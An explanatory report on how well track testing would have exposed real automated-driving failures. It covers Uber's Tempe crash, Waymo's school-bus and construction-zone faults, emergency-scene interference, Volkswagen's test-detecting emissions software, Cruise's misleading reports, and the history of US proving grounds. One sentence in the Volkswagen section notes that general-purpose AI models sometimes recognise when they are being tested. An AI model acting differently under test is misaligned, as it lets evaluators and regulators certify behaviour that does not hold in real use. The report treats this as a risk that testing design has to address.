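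Pedestrians remain the hardest road users to represent. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of research on how tests differ from real driving, counted 109 studies of the realism of scenarios and other road users. Fifty dealt mainly with vehicle traffic and only 12 with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. One study in the review placed a real pedestrian inside a mixed-reality testbed. This method might eventually let people behave naturally in tests without standing in front of a moving car. For now, track tests are more reliable evidence of whether a car can stop for a pedestrian than of whether it can predict what the pedestrian will do.

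### Risks that a track reveals

The ratings below are for a well-equipped track with competent examiners. A rating of "well" means that a few weeks of testing would probably expose a serious fault of that kind.

| Risk | How well a track reveals it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Braking too late for a known hazard, such as a pedestrian between parked vans | Well | Engineers can repeat the event with real sensors and brakes, changing one thing at a time |
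| Misjudging a vehicle that cuts in or turns across the car's path | Well | Robot-driven targets arrive on time and can take most collisions |
| Weak brakes or a failed sensor | Well | Engineers can disable a part on purpose without endangering the public |
| Errors in a simulator | Well, for events that a track can host | Engineers can stage the same event and compare the results |
| Poor perception at night or in bad weather | Partly | Some tracks can make rain and fog, but not every combination of glare, dirt and clothing |
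| Conflicts at highway speed | Partly | Newer targets are fast enough, but small sites lack room and some head-on crashes are too violent to stage |
| Misreading what a person intends to do | Partly | Dummies cannot respond to the car, and human actors know the script |
| Work zones and people directing traffic | Partly | Testers can build a few layouts, while road crews improvise many more |
| Crowds and heavy traffic | Partly | Physical tests have few actors, and virtual ones are only as realistic as the simulator |
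| Rare mistakes in common situations | Hardly at all | Even hundreds of clean runs leave room for a failure rate that would be intolerable on the road |
| Hazards that nobody has thought of | Hardly at all | Testers stage events that someone has already described |
| The overall rate of deaths and serious injuries | Hardly at all | The mileage is out of reach, and laps of a track are a poor sample of real roads |
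| Problems that involve a whole fleet, such as many robotaxis stopping at once | Hardly at all | A test normally involves one car, without a city's traffic or phone network around it |
| Software that works only in familiar test conditions | Hardly at all | The fault appears when the car goes somewhere else |

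## Road failures that a track would and would not have caught

The ratings in that table are predictions, which can be checked against four well-documented failures. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Waymo's robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses and into freeway construction zones. Driverless cars have also got in the way of ambulances and fire crews.

Engineers can stage almost any event on a track once it has happened, so hindsight makes track testing look more effective than it is. A fairer question is whether an examiner would have had a reason to include the event beforehand. Published lists of behavioral competencies help answer this. NHTSA's first policy on automated vehicles, from September 2016, contained 28 competencies recommended by California PATH, a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo's first safety report,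 from October 2017, listed the same 28 and added others that Waymo tested.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's software was driving a modified Volvo SUV on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, with one operator at the wheel. A woman in a dark coat was pushing a bicycle across the road, under street lights but away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

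The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before a test car hit a woman. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two before trying "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Most of the time it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

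The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this pause to avoid violent braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. The pause applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. If a crash was unavoidable when the pause ended, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

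When the pause began, the car was doing 43 mph (19.3 metres a second) and was about 22 metres from the woman. Had it braked at 7 metres per second squared from that moment, its speed at impact would have been

√(v² − 2ad) = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 mph. Uber's limit on how quickly the braking could build up would have made the real figure higher.

A simple track test would very probably have exposed the pause. Under Uber's braking limits, a car travelling at 40 mph needed about 35 metres to stop, even if it reacted at once. If a dummy had emerged from between parked vans 32 metres ahead, the car would have treated it as an emergency and waited a second before doing anything.

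The software's misclassification of the woman might have been harder to find on a track. The software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians outside crosswalks, but it could sometimes predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It might therefore have passed that part of the test with a standard walking dummy. The bicycle may well have caused the misclassification, so an examiner would have needed to vary what the dummy carried or pushed.

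None of this required much foresight. Waymo's list, published five months before the crash, included pedestrians in the road away from crosswalks. Euro NCAP was also testing ordinary cars against dummies of crossing adults. In its 2017 tests, a Volvo with the same generation of automatic braking as the Uber car avoided the dummy at speeds up to 37 mph. The 2016 federal list, however, included yielding to pedestrians only at intersections and crosswalks, so an examiner who followed it exactly could have missed the problem.

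Uber also knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its operators routinely encountered them, and the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to prepare operators for this. It is unclear whether Uber ever tested the software itself against those dummies. Its fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but the company had evidently not fixed the fault as a result.

After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British test centre, re-staged it on a track with a standard Volvo of the same model. With its factory automatic braking switched on, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Uber had disabled that system whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo also simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other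 three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was looking down at a television show streaming on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the cars.

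A track test of the car would not have revealed the operator's phone use, since an operator who knows that examiners are watching will probably put the phone away. A good result might even have made the operator less attentive because, as the NTSB points out, people monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers must generally stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early.

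According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had programmed its cars not to hold up school buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault and no collisions. It updated every affected car by 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

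A school bus would have been an obvious thing for an examiner to include. Waymo's 2017 list named school buses, though the federal list covered them only under a general competency for obeying traffic laws. The bigger problem would have been that, according to Waymo, the fault appeared only with the new release, so a car could have passed a driving test in July and broken the law in September. To catch it, someone would have had to repeat the test for each release.

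The examiner would also have had to keep the bus in place long enough to see what the car did after its first response. These cars usually slowed or stopped correctly at first, so they would have passed a test that ended when the car came to rest. Even with longer tests, a few dozen runs might not have revealed an occasional fault.

Austin's school district gave Waymo some controlled exposure to its buses. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo describes a "collaborative data collection" with the district that covered various light patterns and conditions, and reports a material improvement in its cars' performance. But the violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026 and asked Waymo to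 keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. It isn't clear how much Waymo had used the data by then.

One of those violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which happened on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children on a wide Austin street. After three human drivers passed the bus, the Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote staff. A fourth driver passed before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a fifth human driver followed it.

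Recordings of flashing lights can help software recognise a bus. They would have done little about the autumn fault, in which cars had already stopped for the bus and then drove off for another reason. They might have helped in January, because a more confident system would not have needed a remote agent's answer. But the agent's answer was wrong, and a test of the car alone would not have included the agent. An examiner could fix this by sending the car's questions to the usual remote staff without telling them it was a test. The examiner could also have other vehicles drive past the bus, as five human drivers did that morning, though it is unknown whether those drivers influenced the agent.

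The federal inquiry is still open. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began a recall query covering 2,895 Waymos to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the update. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, points out that the public filing hides the total. The query is not a finding that the fix failed.

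Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The sessions in Austin didn't fix the problem immediately, but they may have contributed to a later improvement.

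### Closed freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after nearly two years of trips with employees. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who noticed the car struggling as the lanes merged.

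Waymo suspended its freeway service the next day. It later recalled 3,871 vehicles, its second recall in just over a month according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The update addresses both problems and slows the car when it may be in a construction zone. Waymo started returning to freeways on 25 June.

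Unlike the school-bus fault, this one was not introduced by a particular release, and the recall covers versions of the system going back to March 2022. The 2016 federal list included work zones, temporary traffic signs and restrictions on ramps, so an examiner would have had good reason to test for all three. An examiner can also easily stage a closure on any track with a ramp by putting up the usual signs and seeing whether the car stays out.

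The Bay Area failure would have been easier to miss. A car on an empty track might stay on the correct side of the cones every time. The fault may have shown up only when another hazard, such as a vehicle merging from the side, made the gap between the cones look like the safer choice. Testers could stage such a conflict, but covering even ten cone layouts, ten other hazards, five speeds and three kinds of light would take 1,500 runs, or 150 days at ten runs a day. A developer would do better to search these cases in simulation and test the worst ones on the track.

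Twelve of the 13 cars in the filing went wrong on just two days. A fleet runs the same software, so if one car mishandles a road layout, the next is likely to mishandle it too. The earlier 3/n calculation assumes independent trials, but these mistakes were clustered. A fault that looks rare when averaged over a year of construction zones can put seven cars in the same kind of danger in one day. The damage then depends on how soon the company notices and pulls back its other cars, which a test of one car would not measure.

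### Emergency scenes

In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to self-driving companies about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the letter described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency". *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that the agency wanted solutions by the end of the month.

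No investigator appears to have published a technical cause, and there may be more than one. A car that doesn't detect a flare has a perception problem. A car that detects an ambulance and stops, but blocks a narrow street, has chosen a poor place to stop. A car waiting for remote staff may have no software problem.

Developers had plenty of warning, since the 2016 list included responding to emergency vehicles and following directions from police and other first responders. In 2017 Waymo worked with the police and fire departments of Chandler, Arizona. Their vehicles drove around Waymo's cars by day and night so that the cars' sensors could record the lights and sirens, similar to what Austin did with its buses. This presumably helped Waymo's cars recognise a fire engine, but a fire engine coming up behind a car is far simpler to handle than a street full of hoses, smoke and people waving.

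Examiners can stage some of these events well on a track. They can send an ambulance up behind a car, place flares across a lane or have an officer signal the car to turn round. Firefighters could also improvise a scene without telling the engineers what to expect, which would be a harder and more realistic test than a published layout.

A track test could also show how hard it is to move a stopped car. Morrison complained in Claims Journal that crews don't bring extra people to an emergency to drive vehicles away. An examiner could block a fire engine with a driverless car and time how long a firefighter takes to get it moved, including any call to the company. A limit of perhaps 30 seconds would be easy to understand and enforce.

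However, a track result would apply only when remote staff answer quickly. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos sent remote staff so many requests about dead traffic lights that some cars waited in the street for an answer. A track test with one car would not have shown that delay. Checking for it would require a drill with the company's whole remote operation, or a simulation of a large number of requests arriving at once.

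### Verdicts on each failure

The verdicts below assume a competent examiner who had the two published lists but did not know what would happen later.

| Failure | On a list beforehand? | Would a track test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking | Partly; the lists covered pedestrians but not the pause | Very probably |
| Uber's software misclassifying a woman with a bicycle | Yes, on Waymo's list, though without the bicycle | Probably, if the examiner varied the dummy |
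| Uber's operator watching a phone | No | No |
| Waymos driving on before a school bus had finished | Yes, on Waymo's list | Probably, but only if someone repeated a long test after the new release |
| A remote agent giving the wrong answer about a bus | No | Only if the test included the remote staff |
| Waymos passing signs for a closed ramp | Yes | Probably |
| Waymos driving between cones into roadworks | Yes, in general terms | Perhaps, if the examiner added another hazard |
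| Cars missing flares, cones or flashing lights | Yes | Probably, for the common arrangements |
| Cars getting in the way at an improvised emergency scene | Yes, in general terms | Sometimes |
| Too many requests for remote staff at once | No | No |

An examiner could have staged the pedestrian, the bus or the closed ramp in an afternoon, since each was a foreseeable single event. Cones and emergency scenes are difficult mainly because they vary so much. The clusters of construction-zone entries and the queue for remote staff resulted from the scale of operations. In Tempe and in the January bus incident, the person responsible for catching the software's mistakes or resolving uncertain cases made an error.

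Listing a competency evidently wasn't enough to prevent these failures. "Detect and respond to work zones" could mean slowing down for one row of cones or coping with a badly marked merge at night. How well NHTSA's planned rule on behavioral competencies works will therefore depend heavily on how the agency turns each item into a test, and on whether companies must repeat the test when they change the software.

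A third-party track test might be particularly useful after a recall, when the examiner knows exactly what went wrong. Waymo checked its own school-bus fix before installing it, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified came later. An outside examiner could have staged the original failure with the new software, then added partly hidden bus lights, impatient drivers and a remote agent who didn't know about the test. A few days of testing would not have proved the fix complete, but it could have given Austin's schools some evidence that didn't come from Waymo.

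## Known tests, withheld results and conflicts of interest

An outside test of Waymo's school-bus fix would have been credible mainly because the tester had nothing to gain from a pass. But an independent test can still give a misleading result if the developer fitted the car to a test it knew in advance, or if the bad runs are never made public.

Public ownership of a track does not by itself solve any of these problems. The University of Michigan owns Mcity and also has a financial interest in May Mobility, whose shuttle it tested there. Universities have often evaluated automated vehicles in partnership with the developers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such partnerships give researchers access they would otherwise lack, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A carmaker can rehearse a published test as easily on a public track as on its own, and public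 tracks generally keep customers' results confidential.

### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

Tests at a government laboratory helped reveal the best-known case of test recognition. In 2013, engineers from West Virginia University, funded by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured nitrogen oxides from diesel cars sold in the United States. Two Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, met the legal limit when they followed the official driving cycle on rollers at a California state laboratory. When the engineers then drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so road driving alone couldn't explain the excess.

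Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect when a car was on rollers in a laboratory, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency later said that emissions on the road were up to 40 times the limit.

Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulators tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

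The state owned the laboratory and had no stake in Volkswagen's sales, but the cars still passed there. The problem became apparent only when someone compared the laboratory's results with results from the road. An automated driving system could recognise a test track more easily than Volkswagen's diesels recognised a laboratory test on rollers, because it usually has a detailed map and can determine its location. No case of a self-driving car cheating on a test in this way has come to light. General-purpose AI models sometimes recognise tests without being programmed to.

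### Cars fitted to a published rating

Engineers can fit a car to a test without deceit, by working on whatever the rating measures. In 2012, for example, IIHS began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and carmakers strengthened that corner. Four years later the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on that side, even though the crash was a mirror image of the first and no harder. IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating.

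The evidence on driver aids is more ambiguous. IIHS originally tested automatic braking at 12 and 25 mph. In 2022 AAA drove four cars with automatic braking toward a stationary vehicle, and they avoided it in 17 of 20 runs at 30 mph but only 6 of 20 at 40 mph. In two intersection scenarios, every run ended in a collision. When IIHS raised its test speeds to between 31 and 43 mph in 2024, only one of the first ten small SUVs tested earned a good rating. Carmakers may have stopped improving their systems once they worked at the speeds the old rating required. But a car needs about two and a half times as much distance to brake from 40 mph as from 25, so results were bound to get worse at higher speeds.

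Changes in light and clothing are a better check because they don't affect the braking distance. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2022 that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall but no fewer on unlit roads at night. IIHS had been rating those systems only in daylight. In a later IIHS experiment, two of three cars usually hit a dummy at night, even when it wore reflective strips that would have helped a human driver see it. These results suggest that a good score is a poor guide to conditions just outside the test, though they don't prove that carmakers designed for the rating.

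### What Cruise told officials

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. She had stepped out against a red light. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over. It dragged her more than 20 feet. The car had not detected that she was underneath, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. She survived with severe injuries.

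The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the company's regulators. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood along the car's path. By the next morning, the company's leaders knew about the dragging, as did more than 100 employees, including some who were about to brief officials.

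Cruise's staff planned to play the car's full 45-second recording and wait for questions. Nobody pointed out the dragging in the briefings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the dragging clearly.

| Audience | What Cruise provided | Did it reveal the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
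| News media | A 21-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman | No |
| NHTSA, at the first meeting | A spoken summary and an attempt to play the full video | No; that part of the video failed to play |
| NHTSA, later that day | A copy of the full video | Yes |
| NHTSA, in the one-day and ten-day reports | A written account | No |
| California DMV, at the first meeting | A video, though the two sides disagree about how much of it | Disputed |
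| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video and a discussion | Yes |

Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. In a public statement, Cruise said it had "proactively shared" the full video with its regulators. It added that, in its simulations, a Cruise car in the Nissan's place would have avoided the woman. Its simulation result was hard for outsiders to check and irrelevant to what the Cruise car did after it stopped.

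The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) repeats a claim that Cruise paused the video before the dragging, but a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV saw.

The fines were small for a company that General Motors owned. The state utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA's penalty was $1.5 million (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). In November 2024 Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of conditions so that the Justice Department would defer prosecution. It also paid the woman $8 million (SFist, 2024). Losing the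 permit did far more damage. Cruise never regained it, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service.

The investigation had its own conflict of interest. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not discuss General Motors' own. The lawyers criticised Cruise's leadership severely but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise went further than the report had on intent, accepting responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The state commission had meanwhile rejected calls for an independent inquiry. Quinn Emanuel's report was still useful, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing it.

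### Federal crash reports

Cruise omitted the dragging from a crash report that companies then had to file within a day. Since June 2025, NHTSA's crash-reporting order has instead given companies five days to report a crash if an automated car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if the crash causes a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a tow. They report less serious crashes monthly, and no longer have to report most crashes in which another vehicle hits theirs and does $1,000 or less in damage. This reduces paperwork for minor incidents such as bumps to parked cars, but a run of light rear-end collisions can also be a sign that a car brakes for no good reason.

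Consumer Reports complained that the 2025 changes did little about companies that fail to report crashes. In July 2026, IIHS criticized the data as difficult to use. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, partly because General Motors and Cruise had each reported the same crashes. Nearly all the written accounts contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some entirely. The injury categories did not match those in police records. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion (IIHS).

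Some of this criticism applies to the older records, since the 2025 order ended most duplicate reporting. The largest remaining gap is that companies still don't have to report their mileage. NHTSA declined to add mileage in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice about renewing the order. The agency uses the reports as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also turned down requests for reports of near misses and for independent verification, which it thought would slow the reports down.

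These are reasonable choices for an agency looking for defects, but they don't help a city compare robotaxi companies. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give IIHS and others another chance to ask for mileage data.

### The end of California's disengagement reports

California has gone further on mileage, but in the process it dropped its best-known measure, the count of disengagements. From 2014, companies with testing permits had to report every time a safety driver took over because of a failure or some other concern. The last annual reports covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

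Journalists often ranked companies by miles per disengagement, although the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) says disengagement reports were not designed for that. A company could improve its ranking by telling its drivers to intervene less, which regulators should not encourage. The reports left out simulation, private tracks and commercial service under a deployment permit.

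California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report crashes under every kind of permit, in the federal format, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. They must also report miles travelled and each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive it away. Reports of stuck cars would have been useful during San Francisco's power cut, since the DMV had been learning of such stoppages from news reports and social media.

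The measure replacing disengagements counts a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. If the software works as designed but makes a poor decision, the company may not have to report the takeover. Such takeovers can be very informative, as Waymo found when it used them to check its scenario library. The department says stakeholders asked for the narrower measure to avoid burdensome reporting of events unrelated to safety.

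Companies must also report hard braking, but only during testing and only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. The rule excludes slower streets, although nearly half of the driverless Waymo crashes that IIHS counted happened where the limit was 25 mph or less.

A company applying for a permit must describe its safety case and how the evidence supports it, but doesn't have to submit all the evidence. The DMV can ask for more after an incident. It can also now restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit. This may make companies less likely to hide faults, because admitting one might lead to a smaller operating area instead of the loss of the permit.

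### Random tests, open results and pooled fees

An examiner can publish the rules of a test but withhold the specific cases. The rules might allow a pedestrian to step out anywhere between 25 and 60 metres ahead, in any clothing, by day or night, and the examiner would draw the values at random on the morning of the test. If the software fails in a fifth of the cases the rules allow, ten random draws have about an 89% chance of including a failure. A developer that knew the ten cases in advance could make sure the software passed them all. Euro NCAP does something similar when it measures how badly a car's bonnet would injure a pedestrian's head. The carmaker submits predicted results for a grid of points, and Euro NCAP tests a selection and adjusts the score for any difference.

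A standard can use random test values and still be clear and repeatable, as American manufacturers and NHTSA want, if the car must pass at every value in a published range. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking already sets speed ranges, and the agency may test at any speed within them.

Volkswagen's software detected when a car was in the laboratory, so random test values would not have caught it. To catch that kind of cheating, an examiner has to compare behaviour in the test with behaviour in ordinary use. An authority could compare how early a car brakes for pedestrians on the track with how early it does so in the company's fleet logs, and ask the company to explain a large difference. Examiners could also hail robotaxis as ordinary passengers and watch what the cars do near school buses and closed lanes, though the examiners couldn't stage anything dangerous.

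Testers need to publish failures as well as passes. A car with a one-in-five chance of passing a test has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If its developer can book a track confidentially and announce only the pass, even an honestly run test will mislead people. Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering trials before they start. Testers could do the same, then publish every result along with the software version tested.

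Companies object that openness would expose trade secrets, which is a fair concern for scenario libraries and raw sensor logs. Federal law also bars NHTSA from sharing confidential business information, even with state governments. But the numbers of runs and collisions and the speed at impact reveal little about how the software works. Monthly mileage by city is more sensitive because it could show where a company plans to expand, though publishing it a few months late would remove most of the harm. Waymo supports fuller reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Waymo also has the best published record, so this position is easier for it to take than for other companies.

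Cost is a weaker objection to basic reporting. NHTSA estimates that about 110 companies spend a total of 19,208 hours a year complying with the federal order, or roughly 175 hours each. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and others questioned the agency's estimates, but even twice as many hours would cost little compared with running a robotaxi fleet. Checking every report independently would be expensive and slow, as NHTSA says, but auditors could check a random sample afterwards. Companies could also send state and federal regulators the car's recording with each serious crash report. Cruise's system had the full video ready less than five hours after the crash.

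Pooled fees and assigned examiners, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would address the remaining conflict. Developers could contribute in proportion to the miles they drive, which would protect small companies. IIHS already works somewhat like this, since a carmaker that dislikes its rating cannot switch to another laboratory. Developers would reasonably object that an assigned examiner needs time to learn an unfamiliar system. Assignments of two or three years would reduce the time spent learning new systems without letting the examiner get too close to the developer. The fees could also pay to rent whichever public or private track suited the test.

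## Who has used and paid for American public proving grounds

Track time is not especially scarce in the United States. State governments and public universities have spent heavily on sites for testing automated vehicles, and at least one site has struggled to cover its costs. Supporters usually promised local jobs as well as safer cars. Whether this was a good use of public money depends partly on whether those jobs appeared and partly on whether anyone besides the sites' customers learned anything from the testing.

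### The ten federal designations

In November 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation invited test sites to apply for an official designation. Its *Solicitation of Proposals for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds Pilot* (2016) gave applicants four weeks to submit a proposal of up to 15 pages. They had to name a safety officer and commit to sharing their approach to safety and the safety data from their testing, though another passage exempted proprietary and confidential data. That was a large exception, since a company renting a track could call almost any result confidential. The designation was "not an award of Federal financial assistance."

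The U.S. Department of Transportation received 64 applications for proving ground designations and chose ten on 19 January 2017, the day before President Trump took office. The ten included GoMentum Station, the American Center for Mobility, the Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland, and a Central Florida partnership that planned to use SunTrax (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2017). Pittsburgh shared a designation with a Penn State research institute, and the others went to groups in Texas, San Diego, Iowa City, Wisconsin and North Carolina. The department used "proving ground" loosely. Cities and highway corridors were eligible, and the main facility behind the Iowa designation was a driving simulator.

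Korosec (2017) pointed out in *Here's Where the 10 Federal Self-Driving Car Test Sites Are* that none of the 10 federal test sites was in Arizona, although Ford, Waymo and Cruise were all testing on public roads there. It is unclear whether anyone in Arizona applied. Either way, three of the best-funded developers were evidently not waiting for a designated site.

In its winning application, the American Center for Mobility offered to lead the group of sites, publish non-confidential results through papers and conferences, and get its customers to agree on some data they could all share. It also promised to protect those customers' secrets, conceded that no manufacturer was likely to share everything, and let each customer decide how much to release. The Central Florida Autonomous Vehicle Partnership, another winner, said its testing would provide results and guide national standards. Ramdatt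 (2017), in *Central Florida Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds Partnership*, listed "Smart City" branding and economic development among the other reasons Orlando had for joining the partnership.

According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's report to Congress, *Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds*, none of the ten sites signed a data-sharing agreement with the department or gave it test data or best practices. The planned network never formed. This account comes from an administration that had decided to drop the scheme, and the department admitted that it had done nothing to support the sites. Some sites also had nothing to share yet. The Central Florida group had expected SunTrax to open in 2018, but its first track opened in 2019.

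The department withdrew the titles in October 2018 in its policy document *Automated Vehicles 3.0*. The Eno Center for Transportation's *DOT Releases Version 3.0 of Autonomous Vehicle Guidance* (2018) reports that the department saw no need to "pick winners and losers" when companies were already testing in so many places. Goldin's *USDOT Releases AV 3.0* (2018) reports that the department also said in the policy document that it had given the ten sites no federal benefits on the basis of their titles. In its report to Congress, the department said it could not justify choosing some sites over others, a fair criticism given that the selection was made in one month with no published reasons.

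### Federal money after the titles

The ten sites' federal designations never carried any money, although some later accounts say the sites lost $20 million in federal funding along with them. "There was never money tied to that," Tom Banta, the Iowa group's director of strategic growth, told Schmidt (2018) in *Corridor's autonomous car research 'very competitive'*. In 2018, more than a year after the designations, Congress provided $60 million for demonstrations of automated driving, and an explanatory statement directed the U.S. Department of Transportation to give at least $20 million of it to designated sites. The department dropped the designations before it chose any grant recipients and told applicants that the former sites would get no priority, according to its *ADS Grant Pre-Award Frequently Asked Questions*.

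Three of the former sites still benefited from federal grants. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Secretary of Transportation Announces Automated Driving System Demonstration Grant Winners* (2019) lists eight grants, including $7.5 million to GoMentum's parent, the Contra Costa Transportation Authority, and about $7 million to the University of Iowa. Detroit won $7.5 million for a project whose partners included Mcity and the American Center for Mobility, according to the Office of Senator Gary Peters' *Peters, Dingell, Stabenow Announce $7.5 Million Federal Grant for Michigan's Mobility Ecosystem*. The three projects received about $22 million in total, slightly more than Congress had wanted for all the designated sites, though much of that money went to partners.

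The grants also required winners to agree to share data before they received any money, even though one applicant had warned that companies were reluctant to do so. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ADS Demonstration Grants* now offers the public access to the data they collected. Funding that required data sharing therefore produced more than a title that came with a promise. However, the data come from the funded demonstrations, so they do not cover the other companies that rented the same tracks.

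### What Michigan spent at Willow Run

The American Center for Mobility began as a plan to replace lost factory jobs. The area around Ypsilanti lost 14,000 car-manufacturing jobs between 2001 and 2014, and the last few hundred workers left General Motors' Willow Run transmission plant at the end of 2010. Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news outlet, reported this history in 2025, using an audit and state documents it obtained through a public records request. The original forecast was that a $90 million investment could create 7,800 jobs in the region, including about 2,000 on the site.

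| State support | Amount | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up loan from the Michigan Economic Development Corporation | $15 million | The state forgave it |
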